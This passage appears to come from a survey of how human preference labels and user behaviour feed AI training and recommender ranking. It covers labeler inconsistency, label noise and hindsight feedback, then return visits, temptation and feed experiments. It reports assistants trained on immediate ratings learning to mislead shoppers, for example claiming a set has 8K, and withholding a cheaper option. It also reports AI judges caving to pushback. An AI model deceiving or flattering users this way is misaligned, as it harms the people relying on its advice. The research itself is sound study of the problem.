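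Three of the six questions were easy: over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three contested questions, they departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues report a rate of about 10–18% for contested questions. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis never changed an answer. The researchers had recruited 82 people and kept those who answered at least half of the questions, while the smaller study kept 19 of 30. People who stick with such a task are probably more careful than those who drop out, so the true rate of change may be higher.

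Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. After each choice, a window asked people to confirm it, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On contested questions, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice than over answers that matched it. For one question, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds. People changed their answers most when the two patients were nearly tied by their own standards, which the researchers estimated from the rest of their choices. This complicates model training, because near-ties are also the most informative questions. An easy question reveals little about how someone weighs years of life against dependants, since almost any weights would produce the same answer.

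Judgements of AI answers can be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer with access to stored facts about the person and the other without. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. People could also say that the answers were about the same, so some of the mismatches were changes to a tie rather than to the other answer.

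Labelers are more consistent when they judge how similar two answers are than when they judge which is better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed, and their ratings stayed highly consistent. So the instability in preference labels probably comes more from deciding which answer is better than from the effort of reading two answers.

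### The ceiling on accuracy

A model that predicts a person's later answer can't be expected to do so perfectly if she would not always repeat the answer herself. Suppose she has a settled view on each question, and each answer she gives matches it with probability *p*. Two answers agree if both match her view or both miss it. If her errors are independent, the probability of agreement, *a*, is

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

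If a labeler who is asked the same question twice gives the same answer 80% of the time, each answer matches her settled view about 89% of the time. A model that always predicted her settled view would therefore match a later answer about 89% of the time. A model that matched it 80% of the time would predict it as well as her own earlier answer does.

| Comparisons | Same answer twice | Best score against one later answer |
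|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 89% |
| AI answers, all repeated pairs | 68% | 80% |
| AI answers, one "much better" | 74% | 85% |
| AI answers, one "slightly better" | 59% | 71% |

The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, which is fairly good against a ceiling of 85%, though it would be mediocre against 100%. The researchers tested it only on strong preferences because the slight ones were so unstable. The 85% is a rough estimate from only 46 repeated comparisons, so the true ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

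The formula tends to set the ceiling too high. If a labeler is swayed by length both times, or remembers her first answer, her two answers will agree more often than they would if her errors were independent. Differences in how consistent people are also raise the estimate. The averages and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two answers by one person to a contested question would agree about 80% of the time, which the formula converts to a ceiling of 89%. But a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would have scored about 86%, because some people always gave the same answer while others chose almost at random.

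A model can also exceed the ceiling by predicting the labeler's errors. If a labeler tends to pick whichever answer is on the left, a model that has learned this habit will score higher than one that has learned only her settled view. The extra points are not evidence that the model has learned what she values.

A labeler may have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and on some issues their answers were close to random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A person who picks A over B in three quarters of contexts may have a genuine but weak preference, and training a model on it can be reasonable, but if she has no opinion, the model has nothing to learn. Consistent answers are also limited evidence, because labelers may interpret the question differently. One who always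 takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will each be consistent while answering different questions.

Averaging over many people removes much of the instability. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people like advertisements placed in AI answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and found that the halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. The paper cautions that this figure describes the group's average rather than any one person, so it is not a ceiling on human performance. Such agreement would reassure a company training one assistant for everybody, but not one that wants to serve each user differently.

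Averaging also works only if the errors cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent labelers from a dataset about harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent labelers' ratings must have been skewed in some direction. Removing these labelers also removes their values from the data, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily right.

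### Changed answers and changed rules

A person may change an answer because the case was nearly tied, or because she has started to decide such cases differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish these causes in a larger kidney study. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, and more often when more considerations conflicted.

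To detect a change of rule, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in a session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each of eight features. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's answers to 10,000 random new comparisons, counted how often the predictions agreed, and corrected for chance. If two models agree on 90% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the corrected figure is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The researchers then split both measures at the median to form four groups.

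| | Steady decision rule | Shifting decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Changing answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people whose answers changed while their rule stayed steady weighed many features in every session, which leaves many cases close to a tie. People with steady answers tended to rely more and more on the feature they found most important. The 153 people in the last group kept using many features and changed the weights considerably between sessions.

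That last group is hard to interpret, because careless people who answered at random would also give inconsistent answers, and the models fitted to their separate sessions would disagree. Models fitted to so few answers also disagree for purely statistical reasons. When Boerstler and colleagues generated answers from a fixed rule, models fitted to separate sessions agreed on about 89% of comparisons, compared with about 80% for real people. Fitting models to so few answers might therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models.

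There is some evidence of real change, however. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people, the models' error rate rose with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. Random answers would have been as hard to predict at the start as later, although growing inattention could also cause a rise. Models trained on each person's own answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for these 153 people than for people who were steady in both respects.

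Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI system should follow when someone's preferences change: the latest, an earlier one, some combination, or none of them. They think the answer depends on why the preferences changed. Someone may come to rely on fewer considerations because she has worked out what matters to her, in which case her latest answers should count for more, or because she is tired, in which case her earlier answers are better. Her choices look the same either way, so the researchers want future studies to collect people's reasons too.

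### Swapped choices and wrong labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used the method of the choice-blindness experiments with photographs to test whether labelers would notice if someone changed their judgement. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the comparisons, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

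Their explanations suggest that fewer people had adopted the answer they had rejected. In 21% of the swaps, the person praised something found only in that answer. In 34.5%, her reasons fitted the answer she had chosen, so she may have remembered her choice and not read the page closely. In 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to classify.

The sample was small, and labelers seldom have to defend a choice in ordinary work with only one of the answers on the screen. A more serious limit is that participants never chose between the same answers a second time. A labeler who misses a swap could still make the same choice a week later, and Wu leaves the stability of repeated judgements to future research. The experiment is better evidence that labelers can't be relied on to catch errors in their own records than that their original judgements were arbitrary.

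In a separate experiment, Wu measured what wrong labels do to a reward model. The training data were about 160,000 human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Wu reversed some of the labels at random, trained reward models on the data, and tested them on about 8,500 comparisons with the labels intact. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. In the smaller of two models, the gap halved once about 16% of the labels were reversed, and in the larger, once about 33% were.

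The difference follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. If someone reverses 30% of the labels at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, and the gap falls to 0.49. The model still scores A higher and so predicts the usual winner, but it greatly underestimates how strongly people prefer A.

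Wu checked whether this matters by using the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scoring the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks got worse as the share of wrong labels rose. With half of the labels reversed, they were no better than random, as expected, because such labels contain no information. Yet the scores that the model trained on those labels gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought that selection was working.

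Labelers change their minds most often on close calls, so Wu also reversed only the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps. This nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The test probably overstates the harm from ordinary instability, because reversing every close pair makes the errors consistent, while a labeler who wavers will still get many of those pairs right. The two models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, which is small for a reward model, and Wu did not use them to train a chat assistant.

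Using language models as judges might not help. Wu tested fifteen models from 2025 or earlier, and nine of them almost always objected when told they had chosen the other answer. But when the experimenter said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time.

### The question behind the label

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and elsewhere, deliberately changed the labels people gave. They used a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and earns 50 for reaching its destination. They taught participants these values first, so everyone judged by the same goals. Participants then watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred.

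Even with fixed goals, labelers can reasonably compare two clips in more than one way. Suppose both vehicles start ten moves from the destination. One drives three moves towards it and loses 3 points. The other drives three moves away, picks up two coins and loses only 1 point. A labeler who counts the points scored in each clip will prefer the second, but one who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the first, because that vehicle can still finish with 40 points and the other with only 36. RLHF algorithms have to assume that labelers use one of these rules, and they learn the wrong values if the assumption is false.

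The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards a chosen rule. Showing people the relevant number beside each clip worked for both rules, as did training them to calculate it. Changing the question had a smaller effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved labels measurably towards counting points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them only slightly the other way, perhaps because people already tended to judge decisions without being told to. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question written to encourage a third rule had a clearer effect on how well labels fitted a different rule than on how well they fitted the intended one. The experiments on training and wording had only nine or ten people in each group, so the size of their effects is uncertain.

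Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this as a way to improve training data. If an algorithm assumes that labelers follow a certain rule, the developer can get them to follow it, and in most of the tests the algorithm then learned the game's values better. The researchers could check this because they had set those values themselves. A company that trains labelers to judge chat answers by a particular rule has no such record of what users want. Its reward model might predict the labels more accurately only because the labelers' judgments had become more uniform.

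This makes it hard to treat any label as neutral. Labelers who are simply asked "Which do you prefer?" also have to settle on some rule, and the developer may not know which. Asking again a week later doesn't solve the problem, since a labeler who has learned to count points will count them both times, and high agreement would then show how well she had learned the rule.

### Judging after the outcome

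A second judgement is more useful if the person has learned something in the meantime. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing how the advice turned out. They argue that ordinary RLHF asks people to rate advice before they know its consequences, which rewards an assistant for raising their expectations.

They express this with two values. Let *U*(*s*) be the benefit a person can expect from what she does next if the world is in state *s*. Let *b* be her beliefs about the world after talking to the assistant, and *P* the predictions of a separate model of the world. Then

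$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot tells her that a set has 8K and she is 95% sure it is right, buying the set has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 but a hindsight value of −1. If the chatbot tells the truth and she leaves, both values are 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth in training on foresight, but lower in training on hindsight. The assistant can change *b* by what it says, but not *P*, as long as the model of the world is never given the conversation.

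Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches an ideal judgement as the person sees more of the consequences. Each step of delay multiplies a benefit's weight by γ, so stopping after *N* steps causes an error of at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of possible benefits per step. With γ at 0.9, that limit falls from 9 times the range at *N* = 0 to about 0.05 times at *N* = 50. The proof assumes that people correctly evaluate what they have seen, apart from random mistakes.

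Liang and colleagues got their training feedback from a large language model instead of people. The model played customers who consulted smaller models about shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each simulated customer asked about three options, chose one or none, and then compared the service with that of a second assistant. In the RLHF version, the customer made this comparison immediately. In the RLHS version, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the large model first simulated the outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K. The researchers trained the assistants on 10,000 of these comparisons per task. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten shopping scenarios.

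In one simulated shopping test, the assistant trained on immediate feedback received a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' actual benefit was −0.71. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, its simulations were less accurate, but the benefit was still 0.12. This supports the argument that simulation errors do limited harm if the assistant cannot influence them.

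The researchers then tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping list with one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot about products whose features were hidden. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product. True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

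| | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share of purchases returned) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings were similar across the assistants, but decisions to keep or return the television differed clearly. This is about as favourable a result as supporters of using later free choices could hope for. The buyers had a real alternative and knew the relevant fact. Knowing that fact, rather than the passage of time, seems to explain the difference, since the whole study took about five minutes. Returning an imaginary television also took no effort, whereas people often keep real purchases they regret because sending them back is a nuisance.

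Some kinds of bad advice may not lead to returns. People who bought nothing received no new information and had nothing to return, so an assistant that talked every customer out of buying would have produced no regret. Its true utility would have been 0, higher than the RLHF assistant's −0.16. Liang and colleagues report another failure in a simulated sale. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. The assistant, which had learned from hindsight about purchased items only, mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement. The buyer would have no reason to return it unless she found out about the cheaper one.

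The researchers could calculate true utility only because they had assigned the participants' requirements. A participant wanted 8K because the researchers had told her to, so the study tested whether the assistant gave accurate information when the want was already known, not whether it could work out what someone wants. Outside the laboratory, a buyer might return a television because the chatbot misled her about the resolution, or because she couldn't see the difference at home. The return alone would not show which had happened, and researchers would have no assigned requirement to check it against.

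## Recommender systems: clicks, return visits and survey answers

A recommender system decides which posts, videos or products each user sees, and in what order. Its operator can observe the same people's repeated choices for years. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes how Netflix began with star ratings. Designers found it hard to get people to rate everything they watched or read, so they turned to behaviour they could log without asking. By the mid-2000s, Google News was selecting stories from each user's click history. Most systems now predict several kinds of behaviour, such as clicks, comments and watch time, and combine the predictions in a weighted score.

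A click is weak evidence that a user values an item, because she clicks before she has seen it. The attention she then gives it can also be a poor guide to its value. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, quoted by Social Media Today, warns that careless ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from".

Companies also have a commercial reason to look beyond clicks. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a one-day workshop of 18 people, mostly from seven large platforms, and collect public evidence for what the participants said. In one of their examples, YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone in 2012 and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run.

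| Signal | When the company gets it | Effort for the user | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Before she has seen the item | One tap | A misleading headline |
| Time spent | While she reads or watches | None, beyond staying | Autoplay |
| Explicit control, such as "see less like this" | During or just after the item | Finding and pressing a button | An attempt to harm a rival's post |
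| Survey answer | After the item or the session | Reading and answering a question | The wording of the question |
| Return visit | Hours or weeks later | Opening the app | Habit, or a notification |
| Cancellation | Often months later | Closing an account, perhaps losing contacts | A price rise |

A later signal can take less effort than an immediate one. A return visit takes one tap, while a user who wants an explicit control has to search for it. Workshop participants thought effort mattered, and that bookmarks, long comments and reposts with added text tended to be more valuable for retention (whether users keep coming back) than quicker reactions. Cancelling takes the most effort, but users rarely cancel, and by then the company has lost the chance to serve them better. Return visits happen often enough to learn from, and late enough that some of an item's momentary appeal has worn off.

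### Return visits as evidence of value

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) built a method on that idea at Meta in *System-2 Recommenders*. They began with Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a user with an impulsive and a reflective self either visits the platform or stays away. In the new model, how often she visits rises and falls with her past experience of the platform.

The model is a Hawkes process, a type of point process (a model of events scattered over time) in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. If *λ*(*t*) is the expected number of visits per day at time *t*, then

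$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left[a_{t'}k_1e^{-k_1(t-t')}+b_{t'}k_2e^{-k_2(t-t')}\right],\qquad k_1>k_2$$

Here *μ* is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and the sum covers all her earlier visits. For a visit at time *t′*, *a* is the average number of further visits directly triggered by its momentary appeal, and *b* is the average number directly triggered by its lasting value. The effect of appeal fades at rate *k*₁, and the effect of value fades at the slower rate *k*₂. The platform already has a list of features for every item. It has to learn two sets of tastes for each user, one to calculate *a* and one to calculate *b* from the features of what she saw.

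Suppose the reading-app user spends one evening on clips, with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, and another on essays, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4. The table uses the speeds from Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, 4 and 1, with time measured in days.

| Evening spent on | Added visits per day, just afterwards | One day later | Two days later | Total visits directly triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
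| Essays | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

She returns equally often after either evening, so we can tell the evenings apart by the timing of her visits but not by their number. The clips raise her rate of return more for the first eleven hours, and the essays raise it more after that.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the data follow the model, only one set of parameter values fits the process, and the standard method of estimation finds it as the number of visits grows. The proof requires that the two effects act at different speeds, that sessions vary enough in content, and that what the user sees doesn't depend on the timing of her earlier visits. It separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow one "value" is a further assumption that no number of visits could confirm.

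They tested the method on one simulated user at a time, with 1,000 items described by ten features. It recovered the user's two sets of tastes, but with very large errors when both effects faded at the same speed. Recommending the ten items with the highest estimated value gave the user the most utility possible. Ranking items by value and appeal together, a proxy for engagement, gave roughly half as much when value and appeal conflicted even slightly.

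The simulated user was built to follow the model, so these results confirm the mathematics but do not show that people behave this way. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, and a person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. A company could pool the visits of similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but it would then learn the tastes of the group rather than those of each user.

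### Other reasons to come back

Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addiction, in which a user's visits may have little to do with her experience of the platform. Habit is a serious problem for the method because it also fades slowly. If a month of clips leaves her opening the app every night at eleven, the method will treat those visits as evidence that the clips had lasting value. It can also undervalue something so useful that she has no need to return, such as a video that shows her how to mend a tap.

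Notifications are easier to handle because the company knows when it sent each one. If the app sends a reminder three days after each visit, her return rate will rise on the third day, and the model will attribute the rise to whatever she saw last. To correct for this, the company could add a separate term for reminders to the model or withhold some reminders at random.

A lack of alternatives distorts the evidence from return visits differently. Someone whose friends all use one service may return daily whatever it shows her. If that pressure is constant, the model can include it in *μ*, and the comparison between clips and essays may still be valid. But her high rate of return is then weak evidence of how much she values the service.

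The condition that content must not depend on earlier visit times also rules out many ordinary recommender systems, because they update after each visit. Showing some users a random selection would meet the condition, but those users would get worse recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues expect the method to give better "directional" information than engagement does, on average, even if the model is only roughly right. They cite earlier studies in which utility and long-term retention rose together.

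Their model also gives a reason not to maximise return visits directly. They warn that a platform seeking as many daily users as possible could make every session leave people wanting more, so that this short-lived urge kept bringing them back. Two earlier systems also relied on the timing of visits. In 2017, Jing and Smola used a neural network to predict when users would return, assuming that all of the users' choices served their own interests. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) allows for overuse. In its model, people use the platform more often when recommendations are useful enough and less often when they are not, but heavy use reduces their interest, so the system learns when to suggest a break. Its goal is still to keep engagement high over the long term.

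### Separating temptation from value

Return visits are not the only way to look for the difference between appeal and value. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In their model, each item has an enrichment value *u*, which is whatever the user really wants from it, and a temptation value *v*. She picks the option with the highest choice score, and her rating depends on a feedback score:

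$$\text{choice}=\lambda_Cu+(1-\lambda_C)v,\qquad \text{feedback}=\lambda_Fu+(1-\lambda_F)v,\qquad \lambda_F>\lambda_C$$

The inequality means that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Anwar and colleagues justify this by saying that rating usually involves more reflection. With *λ*C at 0.25 and *λ*F at 0.75, some invented values for the reading app, with a documentary added, give these scores:

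| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 10 | 2 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Documentary | 6 | 7 | 6.75 | 6.25 |
| Clip | 3 | 9 | 7.50 | 4.50 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 8 | 6.25 | 2.75 |

She chooses the clip but would rate the essay highest. If the platform knew both weights and both of an item's scores, it could solve two equations for the item's enrichment and temptation. The clip's scores of 7.5 and 4.5 imply an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9.

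Recommending the most enriching item does not necessarily help her. If the app offers only the essay, she scrolls elsewhere and gets 1. If it offers only the documentary, she watches it and gets 6. If it offers both the documentary and the clip, she takes the clip and gets 3, so the extra option makes her worse off. If her alternative were studying for an exam, the best recommendation might be one dull enough that she goes back to studying, which a platform judged on return visits would count as a failure.

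The model's best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the user's likely alternative. To estimate this, the platform needs ratings, records of what it offered and what people chose, and the average enrichment people get elsewhere, which a survey might provide. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks, whether the platform's items were more or less enriching than the alternatives.

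Anwar and colleagues then used real film ratings from MovieLens, a site with 32 million ratings from about 201,000 people. The site has no record of which films people turned down, so they reconstructed plausible recommendations and choices from the dates of the ratings. They fitted the model on the assumption that temptation did not affect ratings, then treated the result as the truth in a further simulation, where their strategy again did best. This shows that the method can run on realistic tastes in film, but the study did not observe anyone resisting or giving in to temptation.

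The central assumption is plausible for films. One of the researchers describes ordering *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, keeping it for four months and returning it unwatched, then finally watching it on a 15-hour flight. The flight offered few distractions, and the advance order might be the better guide to what the researcher wanted. But the researcher may also have liked the idea of having seen a four-hour classic more than they would have enjoyed watching it on most evenings. A high rating can express the same aspiration, which the model would then count as enrichment.

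### A feed people return to and posts they do not want

Ratings and return visits can favour different products. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to feeds ordered mostly by time instead of predicted engagement. Over three months, their average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. According to Cunningham and colleagues, long experiments on several platforms found that users with chronological feeds also came back less, and the gap lasted for months or years.

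These experiments would strongly support ranking by engagement if return visits showed what people value. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about the posts themselves. Their preregistered audit compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for each user with those from a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side.

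Users also did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones when asked whether they wanted to see such tweets. This difference is small. If the answers were normally distributed, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would still score higher than a chronological one in about 45% of random pairings. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and hostile content but might have reinforced echo chambers, because people may prefer posts from their own side.

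The two findings can both be true. People could find the feed more useful overall and still dislike its politics, and a return visit reflects their response to the whole feed. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. On Facebook, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, partly because the usual ranking includes quality filters as well as predictions of engagement.

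Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used a different baseline, the accounts each user had chosen to follow. Using data from a browser extension, they found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets, along with accounts from the user's own community. Users choose deliberately which accounts to follow, but they may have made those choices years earlier.

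Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, labelled the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users of X (formerly Twitter). They relate the mismatch between feeds and users' stated values to tensions in what users engage with. If those tensions cause the mismatch, predicting engagement more accurately would not remove it.

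### What happens to retention

Companies have also tested rankings that give some weight to an item's quality, as judged by paid raters or a classifier, even when this reduces engagement. Two results collected by Cunningham and colleagues changed direction over time.

| Change to the ranking | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
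| Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks of testing. On that timetable, YouTube would have dropped a change that later increased watch time, and Facebook would have concluded that its quality measures reduced use. Both reversals fit Agarwal and colleagues' assumption that appeal fades faster than value. But these are only two cases, one from a YouTube executive's account and the other from leaked documents and a journalist's book, and Cunningham and colleagues give no margins of error. Habit can also raise watch time and activity, the outcomes measured later.

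The effect of surveys is less certain. Five of the seven platforms were already using answers to questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" in their rankings. Several said that at least one of their models for predicting such answers correlated with long-term retention, but other models did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Small changes in wording also affect the answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is "good for the world". On five-point scales, they mostly choose 4 or 5.

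Surveys that ask broader questions rarely detect any change. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called meaningful social interaction, and the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users kept on the old one for six months. Effects on such measures are typically below 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and many more to detect smaller effects. A null result therefore does not rule out small benefits or harms, or larger ones among a minority.

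### Controls and wishes in words

Explicit controls seem to record a clearer choice, since users press them to change what they see. But most platforms reported that only a few per cent of users touch such controls, apart from following accounts. Users who leave the controls alone are not necessarily content. When Meta let users choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid them by default and let users reveal them, 35% left them hidden. The default determined most of the result, as it did with the retirement plans that Beshears and colleagues studied.

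The few presses that platforms get can still be informative. Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, and adding those predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3%. However, some people report or block posts to stop others seeing them, so not every press reflects personal taste.

Users may also click deliberately to influence later recommendations. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu, many of whom clicked, searched or skipped for this reason. A user tired of seeing the same thing might quickly skip videos she normally enjoys to get the app to offer something different. An engineer who used her skips as ground truth would wrongly conclude that she had stopped liking those videos.

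Typing a request avoids that misunderstanding. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users describe what they want in ordinary language, such as films with a certain mood or posts that challenge their views. The system adds a term to the usual score:

$$\text{new score}=\text{usual score}+w\times\text{predicted match with the request}$$

Running a large language model on every item would be too slow, so the researchers used one to judge 220,000 simulated pairs of requests and films, then trained a faster model to imitate its judgements. The weight *w* sets the balance between what the user says and what she has tended to engage with.

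They tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each user spent eight minutes looking for films with written requests and the usual filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone, in varying order. On seven-point scales, the users rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. They marked 16% of films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

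The participants were film enthusiasts, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and they almost certainly noticed which version had the new feature. The trial was also too short to show whether they would stick with their requests. Someone who asks for thoughtful history documentaries on Sunday may be skipping them all by Thursday, much as Read and van Leeuwen's participants asked for fruit and then took chocolate. Her skips might mean that the request was wrong, or that she made it because she expected to be tempted by something else. In a longer trial, researchers could leave requests in place for a month and regularly ask people, at a quiet moment, whether to keep them.

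### Average effects and individual users

When a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a feed, it can learn which version brings more people back, how large the difference is and how long it lasts. Habits, friends and busy weeks at work, which can distort ordinary records of behaviour, affect both groups about equally, so the company can attribute the difference to the feed. The result is good evidence about average behaviour for someone choosing between two rankings.

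The average can hide opposite effects. Suppose 50 in every 100 users return under the old version and 52 under the new one. The new version may have brought back two people who would have stayed away, or brought back twelve and driven off ten. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because each person saw only one version. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that responses often differ considerably by country, age and frequency of use. Comparing such groups narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't show what a particular user would have done under the other version.

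Even if the company knew that the new feed had caused the reading-app user to come back on Tuesday, it would not know why. She might have wanted to finish an essay, or a clip might have left her with an urge to see the next one. The company could ask her, but it surveys only a small fraction of visits and has to predict the remaining answers from behaviour. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's answers about individual items, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the answers.

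## Field experiments on habit, self-control and social pressure

People may return to an app because they want to, but also out of habit, temptation or social pressure. Field experiments can help separate these causes. Researchers weaken one of them for a randomly chosen group, then see whether that group chooses differently from everyone else.

### Payments and limits

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. An app on participants' phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers counted all of this as social media use, which averaged 153 minutes a day.

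A random quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the others. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, about a fifth of the original reduction. If past use had no effect on present use, the difference would have disappeared when the payments ended. Economists call this effect habit formation. It isn't necessarily harmful, because it could come from learning, or from online friendships that fade when people neglect them.

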